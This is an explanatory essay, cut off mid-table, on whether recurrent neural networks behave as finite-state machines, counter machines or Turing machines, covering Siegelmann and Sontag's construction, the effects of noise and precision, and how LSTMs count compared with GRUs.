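# Do Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Finite-State Machines or Memory Mechanisms?

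## What would it mean for a recurrent network to be a finite-state machine, or to have a memory?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, such as a word in a sentence or a symbol in a string, and after each item it updates a fixed-length vector of numbers called the hidden state. Only this vector passes from one step to the next, so earlier input can affect the network's output only through it. Recurrent networks were widely used in speech recognition and machine translation until the late 2010s, when they were displaced by transformers, which access earlier input directly. Some language models have since adopted newer kinds of recurrent layers.

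There are two common ways to describe what a recurrent network does with its hidden state. One is as a finite-state machine, which is in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another with each new symbol. The other is as a device with a memory, which stores information and retrieves it later. Merrill's (2021) tutorial *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* traces the theory of finite-state machines to the neural network model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, which Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky developed further in 1956.

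### The update rule

Every recurrent network has the same outline:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that step, and $f$ is a function that stays the same throughout the sequence. The initial state $h_0$ is fixed. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a recurrent network in this way, as a system that moves among possibly infinitely many states, with $f$ acting as the transition table. In one of its examples, the hidden state is a pair of numbers that starts at (0, 0). The words "great", "nice" and "good" add 1 to the first number, and "awful", "bad" and "abysmal" add 1 to the second. After "good bad good" the state is (2, 1), and the numbers can grow without limit as the text gets longer.

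That example has an update written by hand. In practice a designer fixes the form of $f$ and training sets the numbers inside it. The oldest form still in common use is the simple or Elman network, after Jeffrey Elman, who introduced it in 1990:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ hold the trained weights. The function tanh squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so no entry of the hidden state can ever leave that range. (Replace tanh with the function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, and the upper limit disappears.)

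Two later designs add gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and uses to control how much of the old state survives. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the update is

$$h_t = (1 - g_t) \circ u_t + g_t \circ h_{t-1}$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, $g_t$ is a gate and $u_t$ is a candidate for the new state, itself the output of a tanh. Each entry of the result is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range too. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second vector, the cell $c_t$:

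$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ (unrelated to the function $f$ above), the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are all separate. Unlike a GRU, the network can therefore set $f_t$ and $i_t$ to 1 at the same time, keeping all of the old value and adding all of the new one. A cell that starts at 0 can then grow by almost 1 per step and be near 100 after a hundred steps. The tanh in the second equation squashes only the cell's output to the rest of the network. The cell's own value passes to the next step unsquashed, so it is part of the LSTM's hidden state, in the sense of everything that reaches the next step.

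In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) pointed out how important this difference is. Until then, researchers had commonly treated the GRU and the LSTM as near-equivalent ways of making training more stable.

### A machine with two states

A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. Some states are accepting. The machine accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends, and rejects the string otherwise.

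For example, a machine with two states, Even and Odd, can determine parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The machine starts in Even, which is the accepting state. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The middle columns of the table below show the machine processing the string 1011.

| Symbol read | State before | State after | Unit switched on in the network |
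|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Odd | (Even, 1) |
| 0 | Odd | Odd | (Odd, 0) |
| 1 | Odd | Even | (Odd, 1) |
| 1 | Even | Odd | (Even, 1) |

The machine ends in Odd and correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s. Its state doesn't record how many 1s there were or where they appeared, because the answer depends only on whether the count is odd or even.

The last column shows how an Elman network can do the same thing. A single unit for "Odd" will not work, because it would have to switch on when exactly one of two conditions holds (the state was Odd, the symbol is 1), and no weighted sum with a threshold can compute that. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, solves this by using one unit for each pair of state and symbol. The unit (Even, 1) needs to switch on when the machine was in Even and the current symbol is 1. The machine was in Even if the unit on at the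 previous step was (Even, 0) or (Odd, 1). So (Even, 1) adds the previous values of those two units to the current symbol, and switches on if the total reaches 2. The other three units work the same way, and exactly one of the four is on at every step. The general method for turning finite-state machines into networks goes back to Minsky, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

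A language, in the technical sense, is a set of strings, and a regular language is one that some finite-state machine can recognise. Regular expressions, which are patterns that use only alternatives, concatenation and repetition, can describe exactly the regular languages.

### Counters, stacks and tapes

Many simple languages are not regular. The standard example is $a^n b^n$, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose a machine with 50 states could recognise it. There are 51 prefixes containing from 1 to 51 a's, so at least two of them, say those with 10 and 30 a's, must leave the machine in the same state. It then responds identically to whatever follows. If it accepts 10 a's followed by 10 b's, it also accepts 30 a's followed by 10 b's, which is not in the language. The same argument works for any fixed number of states.

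A finite-state machine has nowhere to store a number. Merrill describes each of the stronger machines as a finite-state machine attached to a data structure. At each step, the finite-state part sends the data structure one of a few update commands and receives only a limited summary of its contents.

In a counter machine, the structure is one or more integer counters. The machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or reset it, but can check only whether it is zero. For $a^n b^n$, Weiss and colleagues give a machine with one counter and three states: one for the a's, one for the b's, and one for strings that are already invalid because an a came after a b. Each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1. On aabb the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts because it ends in the b state with the counter at zero.

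Counters are not enough when there are several types of bracket to match. With two types, ([]) is correct and ([)] is not, but a separate counter for each type would accept both, because each type has as many closings as openings and the closings never outnumber the openings at any point. The machine has to store the order of the open brackets. After $n$ opening brackets there are $2^n$ possible orders, each requiring a different sequence of closings, but the number of settings a fixed set of counters can reach grows only like a power of $n$. A stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item can be read or removed, solves the problem. The machine pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it checks that the top item matches and removes it.

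A stack, though, returns symbols in reverse order. That suits nested brackets and palindromes, but not checking a copy, as in the language of strings $w\#w$, where the part after the marker must repeat the part before it in the same order. By the time the machine can reach the first symbol of $w$, it has removed all the others. Copying needs a memory that can be read anywhere, classically the tape of a Turing machine, a strip of cells along which the machine moves one cell at a time, reading and rewriting as it goes. To check a copy, the machine marks the first symbol, moves past the #, compares it with the first unmarked symbol there, marks that symbol too, moves back, and repeats. This takes many more steps than there are input symbols, whereas a recurrent network in ordinary use makes only one update per symbol.

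Human languages have at least one case of this kind. In some Swiss German sentences, several objects come first and their verbs follow in the same order, so the links between them cross instead of nesting. Cotterell and colleagues use this example but advise treating it with caution because such sentences are uncommon.

Textbooks usually rank languages by the Chomsky hierarchy, which has four levels, each containing the one before:

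- regular languages, for finite-state machines;
- context-free languages, which have nested structure and need a stack (for some of them, a stack machine that may try several continuations at once);
- context-sensitive languages, for such many-branching Turing machines with a tape no longer than a fixed multiple of the input;
- everything that any Turing machine can recognise.

Counter machines do not fit into this hierarchy. A machine with two counters can recognise $a^n b^n c^n$, which no stack machine can do, because checking the b's removes the a's from the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the c's. Yet no number of counters is enough to match nested brackets of two types, a context-free task that a stack machine can do. An LSTM, whose cell state can grow, resembles a counter machine more than any machine in the hierarchy.

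### Counting the states

A measure that Merrill calls state complexity allows us to compare networks with these machines. It is the number of distinct values that the hidden state can take after $n$ input symbols, as a function of $n$.

The definition is hard to apply because a hidden state is a vector of real numbers, and in theory a real number can hold any amount of information, squashed or not. *Verification of Neural Networks* illustrates this with a number $p$ that starts at 0. Reading a 0 changes $p$ to $p/2$, and reading a 1 changes it to $p/2 + 1/2$. After the input 1, 1, 0, the value has gone from 1/2 to 3/4 to 3/8, which in binary is 0.011, the input written backwards. The value always stays between 0 and 1, but it is different for each of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$. So squashing limits the range of a state but not the number of possible states. The number of states is limited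 by precision, meaning the number of bits available for each real number.

Merrill deals with this by looking at networks in saturation. Multiply all the weights by a factor $N$ and let $N$ grow without end. The gates then output only 0 or 1 and tanh outputs only −1 or 1 (setting aside inputs of exactly zero), and codes that rely on ever finer fractions drop out. For weights $\theta$ and input strings $X$, the state complexity is the size of the set of values that remain:

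$$M(h_n^\theta) = \left|\left\{ \lim_{N\to\infty} h_n^{N\theta}(X) \;:\; X \text{ has length } n \right\}\right|$$

The value for an architecture is the largest that any choice of weights can give. A network always ends in the same state after reading the same string, so it cannot have more states than there are input strings, and the number of input strings is exponential in $n$.

Below that ceiling three kinds of growth matter here.

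| Growth with input length $n$ | Machine | Example | States after 100 symbols | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Finite-state machine | Parity | 2 | 1 |
| Polynomial | Counter machine | Number of a's so far | 101 | 7 |
| Exponential | Stack or tape | A binary string to be copied | about $10^{30}$ | 100 |

By this measure Merrill puts the Elman network and the GRU in the constant class and the LSTM in the polynomial one.

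These statements are about growth. Any network that runs on a computer has a fixed number of hidden units, each with a fixed number of bits, so its number of states is finite, though enormous. A laptop is a finite-state machine in the same sense, but people don't explain laptops that way, because the transition table would be far too large to write down and wouldn't show how the laptop works.

### How many states, and how they are arranged

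The laptop example illustrates a distinction that discussions of recurrent networks often blur. Whether the number of usable states grows with the input is a different question from whether the state has parts that the network can read and write separately.

Suppose a network's hidden state has three slots, each holding one digit, and each input is an instruction such as "put a 7 in slot 2". The network has 1,000 possible states, so it is a finite-state machine and can recognise only regular languages. Its transition table has 30,000 entries, one for each combination of a state and one of the 30 possible instructions. The network can also be described as a memory, with the single rule that the named slot takes the new digit and the other two stay the same. Both descriptions give the same transitions, but someone who has seen only a few hundred of them can work out the rest from the memory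 rule, while a partly filled table gives no way to infer the missing entries.

Nested brackets with a limit on depth are a less artificial case. If there are $k$ types of bracket and never more than $m$ open at once, the language is regular, with one state for each possible sequence of open brackets. The standard construction uses a separate hidden unit for each state, which takes on the order of $k^{m+1}$ units, or $10^{20}$ for 100,000 types and a depth of 3. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) shows that a network can instead store the open brackets as a list, using memory proportional to $m \log k$, and proves that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. In the same example, the list takes roughly 50 bits, about 17 for each bracket. The language is still finite-state, but anyone building such a network, or trying to understand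 one that training had produced, would think of it as a small stack.

A network can also have a growing number of states without having an addressable memory. A single counter, for example, has more states as the input gets longer, but it holds only one number, with no separate parts to look up. Whether a network's number of states is finite or growing therefore does not establish whether it has a memory it can look things up in.

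### What a network can do, what it learns, and what describes it

A proof that some setting of the weights turns a network into a given machine doesn't show that training will find that setting. Weiss and colleagues doubt that training would ever find the delicate constructions behind some of the strongest theoretical results. Trained networks can also do more than the theory of saturated networks predicts. Merrill trained small Elman, GRU and LSTM networks to predict strings of the form $a^n b^n c$, a task that needs more states as $n$ grows. The Elman network and the GRU succeeded on strings about twice as long as any in training, although both are finite-state in saturation. They relied on fine gradations in the hidden state. When Merrill added a little random noise to the state, those two could no longer count, but the LSTM still could. The theory therefore underestimated what the Elman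 network and the GRU can do, though it came close to describing what they can do reliably.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual way to extract a finite-state machine from a trained network. The method treats the hidden state after each input sequence as a separate state, records where each further symbol leads, and merges states that cannot be told apart. The result can be very informative, but it is rather too easy to get some machine, because one exists for any finite set of observations. As Merrill notes, one can always build a tree with a branch for every string in the sample and the correct answer at the end of each branch. That machine fits the sample perfectly but is useless for any string outside it.

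So a good fit is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a network handles $a^n b^n$ correctly for every $n$ up to 100. A finite-state machine with about two hundred states and a single counter would both explain this behaviour, but they predict different results at $n = 101$ and when an experimenter changes the hidden state. If the network keeps a count, some change to the hidden state should make it predict one more b, and the same change should work whether the count is 5 or 80. There is no reason to expect this if the network has two hundred unrelated states.

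## Can a recurrent network compute everything a Turing machine can?

In theory, a recurrent network can compute everything a Turing machine can if its numbers can have as many digits as needed and it can keep running after the input ends. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992; journal version 1995) proved that for every Turing machine there is a recurrent network with a fixed number of units that computes the same function. People usually shorten this result to "recurrent networks are Turing complete". The proof gives explicit instructions for building the network, including where to store the tape.

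The network has the same form as an Elman network, but with a simpler squashing function in place of tanh:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < 0 \\ x & \text{if } 0 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

All the weights are rational numbers. Between 0 and 1 the activation function leaves its input unchanged, so a unit can hold an exact rational number and the network can do arithmetic on it. Outside that range it acts as a threshold. The construction needs both behaviours. If every unit applied a hard threshold instead, each could only hold 0 or 1, so the network would be a finite-state machine.

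### A stack inside one number

Siegelmann and Sontag store a whole stack of bits in a single number $q$ between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The first digit after the point is the top of the stack. A digit of 1 stands for the bit 0, a digit of 3 stands for the bit 1, and an empty stack is $q = 0$. Each stack operation is then a short calculation:

| Operation | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Push bit $b$ | $q/4 + (2b+1)/4$ |
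| Read the top bit | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ |
| Check for an empty stack (0 means empty) | $\sigma(4q)$ |
| Pop, when the top bit is $b$ | $4q - 2b - 1$ |

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, and adding $(2b+1)/4$ writes the new digit in the place this frees. Popping reverses both steps. Here is a short run:

| Step | Calculation | $q$ | $q$ in base 4 | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
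| Start | | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |
| Read the top | σ(1.75 − 2) = 0 | 0.4375 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |
| Pop the 0 | 1.75 − 0 − 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1 |

Reading the top again would now give σ(3 − 2) = 1, which is correct.

The stack holds only bits, but it is encoded in base 4 because using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the possible values. If the top bit is 0, $q$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if the top bit is 1, $q$ is at least 3/4. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, so multiplying by 4 is enough to turn the difference into exactly 0 or 1. In ordinary binary, a stack holding a single 1 would have the value 1/2, and a stack with a 0 on top of a long run of 1s could come arbitrarily close to 1/2, so no fixed weight could separate the two in every case. An empty stack would also have the same value as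 a stack of 0s.

### From two stacks to a Turing machine

Two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape. One holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right, and the other holds everything to its left, each with the symbol nearest the head on top. If the tape reads 1011 and the head is on the third symbol, the right-hand stack contains 1, 1 and the left-hand stack contains 0, 1, from top to bottom. To move the head one place to the right, the network pops a 1 from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one.

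The rest of a Turing machine is a finite-state machine, and the network can represent its states with units that switch on and off, as in the parity example. What remains is to make the operation on each stack depend on the current state and on the top symbols. This looks as if it requires multiplying a stack's value by a yes-or-no signal, whereas an Elman-type network can only take weighted sums and squash them. Jordan Pollack, who had earlier designed a Turing-complete network that did use multiplication, conjectured that it was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided it with a simple identity. If $\beta$ is 0 or 1 and $q$ is between 0 and 1, then

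$$\sigma(q + \beta - 1) = \beta q$$

The left side is $q$ when $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma(q-1) = 0$ when $\beta = 0$. So at every step the network computes four candidate values for each stack (unchanged, 0 pushed, 1 pushed, popped), uses the identity to set three of them to 0, and adds up the results.

The network takes four updates to simulate one step of the Turing machine. Five more units load the input by pushing each arriving bit onto a stack, and ten more write out the answer one bit at a time. Simulating a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, takes 1,058 units with this method. Siegelmann and Sontag thought this number could be greatly reduced. Chung and Siegelmann's 2021 paper, *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a version with 40 units that needs three updates per machine step.

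The finished network is a finite-state machine with a memory, and its hidden state contains both. The memory consists of two numbers that together hold the entire tape, with no separate slots for individual symbols. To reach a symbol deep in one number, the network has to move every symbol above it to the other number.

Restricting the weights to rational numbers keeps the network from being too powerful. A real number can have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a single real weight could contain the answers to problems that no Turing machine can solve. Siegelmann and Sontag noted that networks with real weights can compute any function from strings to strings, given exponential time. Nobody takes this as a description of a buildable device, but it shows how much the network's power depends on the digits of its weights.

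### Unlimited precision and unlimited time

According to Cotterell and colleagues, giving a recurrent network both arbitrary precision and unbounded computation between symbols moves it from the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy, with finite-state machines, directly to the top, with Turing machines. Neither assumption holds for networks in ordinary use.

The precision a network needs grows with the length of the tape. Each push uses two more binary digits, so a 32-bit number has room for at most 16 symbols, and Weiss and colleagues put the limit at roughly 15 pushes of zero. After that, rounding destroys the oldest symbols. Doubling the precision to 64 bits only doubles the stack depth.

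The time assumption is easier to overlook, because the 1992 paper describes the simulation as taking "linear time". Merrill points out that this means linear in the Turing machine's running time, which may be far longer than the input. A network in ordinary use updates once per symbol and must have its answer ready when the input ends. Weiss and colleagues observe that a Turing machine under this restriction can use only tape proportional to the input length, and so can recognise at most the context-sensitive languages, even with perfect precision. It may well not recognise all of these, because some machines, such as the copy-checking machine described earlier, would run out of time long before they used that much tape.

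### What noise does

A further problem with analogue devices, such as electronic circuits that represent numbers as voltages, is that their values are always slightly off. Pushing onto the fractional stack divides an error in $q$ by 4, but popping multiplies it by 4, so an error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops. This is more than the gap of 0.25 between a top bit of 0 and a top bit of 1, so the network can misread the bit. Reducing the initial error to a quarter of its size allows only one more pop.

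In the late 1990s, Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that no encoding can avoid this. They considered any system with a fixed number of units whose values stay within a fixed range, and let random noise disturb the state after every update. The system must give the right answer with probability at least $1/2 + \rho$, for some fixed $\rho > 0$. Under a mild smoothness condition on the noise, such a system can recognise only regular languages. This holds no matter how small the noise is or how long the system runs, even if its weights are real numbers.

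Roughly, the proof starts from the fact that after a noisy update, the system's state is a probability distribution instead of a single point. In a bounded space, only finitely many distributions of a given smoothness can all differ from one another by more than a given amount. If two input strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the system has to treat them alike whatever symbols come next, because further noisy steps cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. The input strings therefore fall into finitely many groups, which act as the states of a finite-state machine.

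A recurrent network can still implement any finite-state machine when noise is bounded. Maass and Orponen showed that for every regular language there is some $\eta > 0$ and some network that recognises the language without error, as long as the noise never moves any unit by more than $\eta$. Such a network can keep its states far enough apart that the noise never turns one into another.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no such bound, so a large jump, though rare, can happen at any step. Maass and Sontag found in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that networks with this noise can recognise only the definite languages. A language is definite if, for some fixed $r$, the last $r$ symbols of a string determine whether it belongs, apart from a finite list of short exceptions. "Ends with 0" is a definite language, but parity is not,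 and neither is "begins with 0", although a finite-state machine can recognise it by remembering only the first symbol.

The reason is that the noise gradually erases the past. At each step there is some probability, at least $c$, that the noise sends the network to a state drawn from one fixed distribution, regardless of where it was before. The influence of any earlier difference therefore shrinks by a factor of $1 - c$ or more per step. If the network has to be right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, then once

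$$(1-c)^r < 2\varepsilon$$

anything that happened more than $r$ symbols ago can no longer change its answer.

How much this matters depends on $c$. For a network that must be right at least 75% of the time, $r$ is 69 if $c$ is 0.01, but about 700,000 if $c$ is one in a million. So with weak noise, the theorem still allows a network to recognise "begins with 0" on any string it is likely to be given. The result for smaller, bounded noise seems to me more damaging to the fractional stack, because the stack then fails after a handful of pops. Neither theorem applies directly to digital computers, because they round numbers the same way every time.

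### Moving the tape out of the digits

Some constructions do not need unlimited precision. Chung and Siegelmann list three places where a network can store an unbounded tape: the digits of a few units, a set of units that grows during the computation, and a separate memory that grows. Their main result uses the third option, combining 54 fixed-precision units with two stacks that sit outside the network and grow when necessary.

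The network holds only the few symbols nearest the head. Suppose each number can store three symbols and the tape has eight symbols to the left of the head. The network keeps the nearest two, and the left-hand stack stores the other six as two numbers of three symbols each. When the network has used up its own symbols, it pops a number from the stack, and when it has too many, it pushes one. The numbers further down the stack do not change in the meantime, so they do not degrade.

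This restores Turing completeness with realistic numbers, but the unbounded part is now an external memory, and the recurrent network is its controller. Without the growing stacks, Chung and Siegelmann's construction handles only a tape of fixed length, and the number of units it needs increases in proportion to that length. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also cannot train these stacks directly, because it calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the result, and pushing and popping are all-or-nothing operations.

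Researchers had designed stacks that gradient descent can train, in which the network may push or pop a fraction of a symbol. These tend to drift. If a network pushes a symbol with strength 0.98 and pops it with strength 0.97, it leaves 0.01 of the symbol behind, and after a hundred repetitions a whole symbol has appeared on a stack that should be empty. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, designed a stack that corrects itself. Each position in their stack has its own set of units. An update first mixes every position with its neighbours, according to how strongly the network is pushing or popping, and then passes each value $x$ through a steep curve:

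$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x - 1/2)}}$$

With $H = 20$, a value that has drifted from 1 to 0.95 becomes 0.9999, and one that has drifted from 0 to 0.05 becomes 0.0001. Stogin and colleagues proved that if $H$ is large enough, the whole system stays within a chosen small distance of an ideal stack machine for strings of any length.

A later version of the work, *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, joins two such stacks into a tape and needs only seven bounded-precision units besides the stacks. The paper accepts that plain recurrent networks are "technically" Turing complete but describes them as closest to finite-state machines. It objects to tapes made of digits partly because such a tape is not separate from the rest of the network.

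Neither construction contradicts Maass and Orponen, whose theorem assumes a fixed number of units. A stack that can add units has no fixed limit on how many states it can distinguish. The self-correcting stack also illustrates what a reliable memory requires. It stores each symbol in its own place and restores it to a clean value at every step, while the fractional stack does neither.

### Networks that assign probabilities

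Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem is about computing an answer from an input, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and thereby to every string. In *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023), Nowak, Svete and colleagues extended the theorem to language models by replacing the ordinary Turing machine with a probabilistic one, which chooses among its possible moves at random and writes symbols as it goes.

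They start from the two-stack network, whose hidden state already encodes the machine's state and the symbol on top of the stack. They set the output weights so that each combination of state and stack symbol gives the correct probabilities for the next symbol. The network draws a symbol from these probabilities and receives it as its next input, and that symbol determines the machine's move. To give the network extra computation steps between words, they also let it produce an empty symbol, which they delete from the final text. With empty symbols allowed, the network can match any probabilistic two-stack machine in which the current configuration and the drawn symbol always determine the next move.

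Without the empty symbol, the network must produce a real symbol at every step of the machine. Nowak and colleagues show that it can still match probabilistic Turing machines that work under the same restriction and never have two different moves for the same symbol. These machines are strictly weaker than general probabilistic Turing machines. The simulation uses several internal updates for each move, so "one step per symbol" is best understood here as a fixed number of updates per symbol. The result is only a lower bound, probably not a tight one, and the exact power of such networks is an open question.

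Both results assume exact fractions. Nowak and colleagues defend this as a reasonable approximation, since a network with $D$ units of 64 bits each can have as many as $2^{64D}$ states. I don't think this answers the objection from Weiss and colleagues, because the construction keeps each stack in one unit, and a 64-bit unit has room for at most 32 symbols however many other units there are. One could spread the stack over more units, as Nowak and colleagues suggest, but then the size of the network limits the depth of the stack.

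### What follows for trained networks

The construction implies very little about what a trained network will do. Merrill, like Weiss and colleagues, doubts that training would find the required weights. The construction suggests a reason, since popping has to multiply by exactly 4 and gradient descent usually ends up only near a good value. In the example above, a weight of 4.01 would turn 0.4375 into 0.7544 instead of 0.75, and each further pop would multiply that error by about four. Nowak and colleagues say they do not expect trained networks to contain such mechanisms. They add that it is unclear how to train a network to take extra steps between symbols, or whether doing so would help on ordinary language tasks.

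Recurrent networks are Turing complete, but this does not show that they can learn a particular task. The update rule also does not confine them to finite-state behaviour, so anyone who claims that a network is "really" a finite-state machine needs a further reason, such as its precision, the noise it has to withstand, or what training produced.

The theorem also limits what can be proved about networks in general. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that no procedure can determine in every case whether a given unit in a network with exact fractions will ever reach the value 0. Because such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the procedure would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Related results apply to comparing a network with a finite-state machine. For networks with hard thresholds,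 it is possible to determine whether a unit will reach 0, because these networks have finitely many states and one can, in principle, check them all.

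## What can each type of recurrent network compute with limited precision?

In ordinary use, a recurrent network updates its state once per input symbol and stores each number in a limited number of bits. Then an Elman network or a GRU can do exactly what a finite-state machine can, while an LSTM can also count. This difference depends on what "limited" means, because if every number has a fixed number of bits, the LSTM is also a finite-state machine.

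### Building a finite-state machine into a network

The parity network described earlier has one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, and the same method works for any finite-state machine. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) gives a simple version with connections of weight 1. Each unit stands for the symbol just read and the state it led to. As in the parity network, the unit adds a signal from the current symbol to one from the previous state, but it then subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with 0.

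Suppose exactly one unit was on, with the value 1. Every unit then receives 0, 1 or 2, and only the unit for the current symbol and the correct next state receives 2. After the subtraction, this unit has the value 1 and all the others have 0. Exactly one unit is therefore on again, and by induction this holds for strings of any length. An output unit adds the values of the units for non-accepting states, which gives 0 if the machine accepts and 1 if it rejects. Rounding never affects the result, because the only numbers involved are −1, 0, 1 and 2.

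A machine with 100 states and two symbols needs 200 units in this scheme. Korsky and Berwick thought this was probably the minimum. However, Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, cite a 1995 proof by Piotr Indyk that on the order of $|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|}$ hard-threshold units are enough, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols and $|Q|$ the number of states.

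### Keeping the states apart

Smooth squashing functions make it harder for a network to keep a finite-state machine's states distinct. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that LSTMs and GRUs use for their gates, approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so small errors feed back into the network at every step. On a long string, these errors might build up until the states are indistinguishable. Omlin and Giles proved in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) that large enough weights prevent this.

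Their network has one unit for each state, plus an output unit. Unlike an Elman network, it multiplies state units by input units, so a single weight can represent the rule that state $j$ and symbol $k$ lead to state $i$. Each such weight is $+H$. A weight of $-H$ switches off the unit for the state that the machine is leaving, and every unit has a bias of $-H/2$. If we ignore signals from the other units, a unit with value $x$ moves at the next step to

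$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x - 1/2)}}$$

Stogin and colleagues later used this same curve in their self-correcting stack. If $H$ is 4 or less, applying the curve repeatedly brings every starting value to 1/2. With $H = 3$, for example, a unit that starts at 1 falls to 0.82 after one step and to 0.52 after ten. If $H$ is more than 4, the unit has two stable values, one near 0 and one near 1, and after a small disturbance it moves back towards the nearer one. For $H = 8$, these values are about 0.021 and 0.979.

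An "off" unit at 0.021 still sends a weak signal. If many states lead to the same state on the same symbol, their signals add up, and at $H = 8$ about 24 of them would switch on a unit that should be off. Larger machines therefore need a larger $H$, but not by much, because the number of states that the proof allows grows exponentially with $H$. Omlin and Giles tested a random 100-state machine on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each, and the network made no errors once $H$ was above 6.3. Their proof, which assumes the worst case at every unit, guarantees correct answers on strings of any length at $H = 10.4$.

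*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, by Merrill, proves a weaker result for Elman networks. For any chosen length, there are finite weights that give the right answer on all shorter strings. Omlin and Giles also describe an earlier construction by Paolo Frasconi and colleagues that needs no multiplication, but usually takes several steps to change state.

### How many states saturation leaves

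These constructions set a lower bound that also applies to gated networks, because a GRU whose gate always selects the new candidate behaves like an Elman network, and an LSTM can do much the same. Merrill uses saturated networks for upper bounds.

A saturated Elman network with $k$ units has at most $2^k$ states, since each unit can only be −1 or 1. In a GRU, each unit starts at 0 and at every step either keeps its old value or takes a candidate value of −1 or 1. Each unit is therefore always −1, 0 or 1, which gives at most $3^k$ states.

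An LSTM cell can go further. In saturation, its update is

$$c_t = a\,c_{t-1} + b, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\},\quad b \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

where $a$ is the forget gate and $b$ is the input gate times the candidate. The cell starts at 0. If it holds a whole number between $-(t-1)$ and $t-1$ before step $t$, it holds a whole number between $-t$ and $t$ afterwards. So after $n$ symbols it has at most $2n + 1$ possible values, and $k$ cells together have at most $(2n+1)^k$, which is $O(n^k)$. The output gate can at most double the possibilities for each cell, so the whole state, cells and outputs together, has at most $(4n+2)^k$ values.

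For networks with ten units or cells, the limits are:

| Symbols read | Elman network | GRU | LSTM cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about $10^{13}$ |
| 100 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about $10^{23}$ |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about $10^{33}$ |

The number of states still grows too slowly for copying long strings. A network that has to repeat a string of $n$ bits must be in a different state after each of the $2^n$ possible strings, because it would give the same output for any two strings that left it in the same state. With ten cells, the LSTM has at most $402^{10}$ states, or about $2^{87}$, after 100 bits, which is too few for the $2^{100}$ possible strings. Copying 1,000 bits takes at least 84 cells, and any fixed number of cells is too few once the strings are long enough. The same argument rules out reversing long strings.

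It also rules out some tasks that are closer to understanding a sentence. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, considers logical expressions with the operators written first, such as "or 0 1". A single counter can check that an expression is well formed by adding 1 for each two-place operator, subtracting 1 for each value, and checking that the total ends at −1. But no counter machine that takes one step per symbol can correctly evaluate all such expressions. If an expression begins with $p$ operators, each of them "and" or "or", there are $2^p$ possible beginnings, and any two of them give different results for some sequence of values that could follow. The machine would need a different configuration for each beginning, but its number of configurations grows only polynomially with $p$. A network that checks the syntax perfectly may therefore keep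 no usable record of the expression's structure.

### How an LSTM counts and why a GRU cannot

The upper bound does not by itself show that an LSTM can count. Weiss and colleagues gave the construction, which uses one cell for each counter and needs only extreme gate values:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $c + 1$ |
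| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | $c - 1$ |
| Leave unchanged | 1 | 0 | either | $c$ |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | either | 0 |

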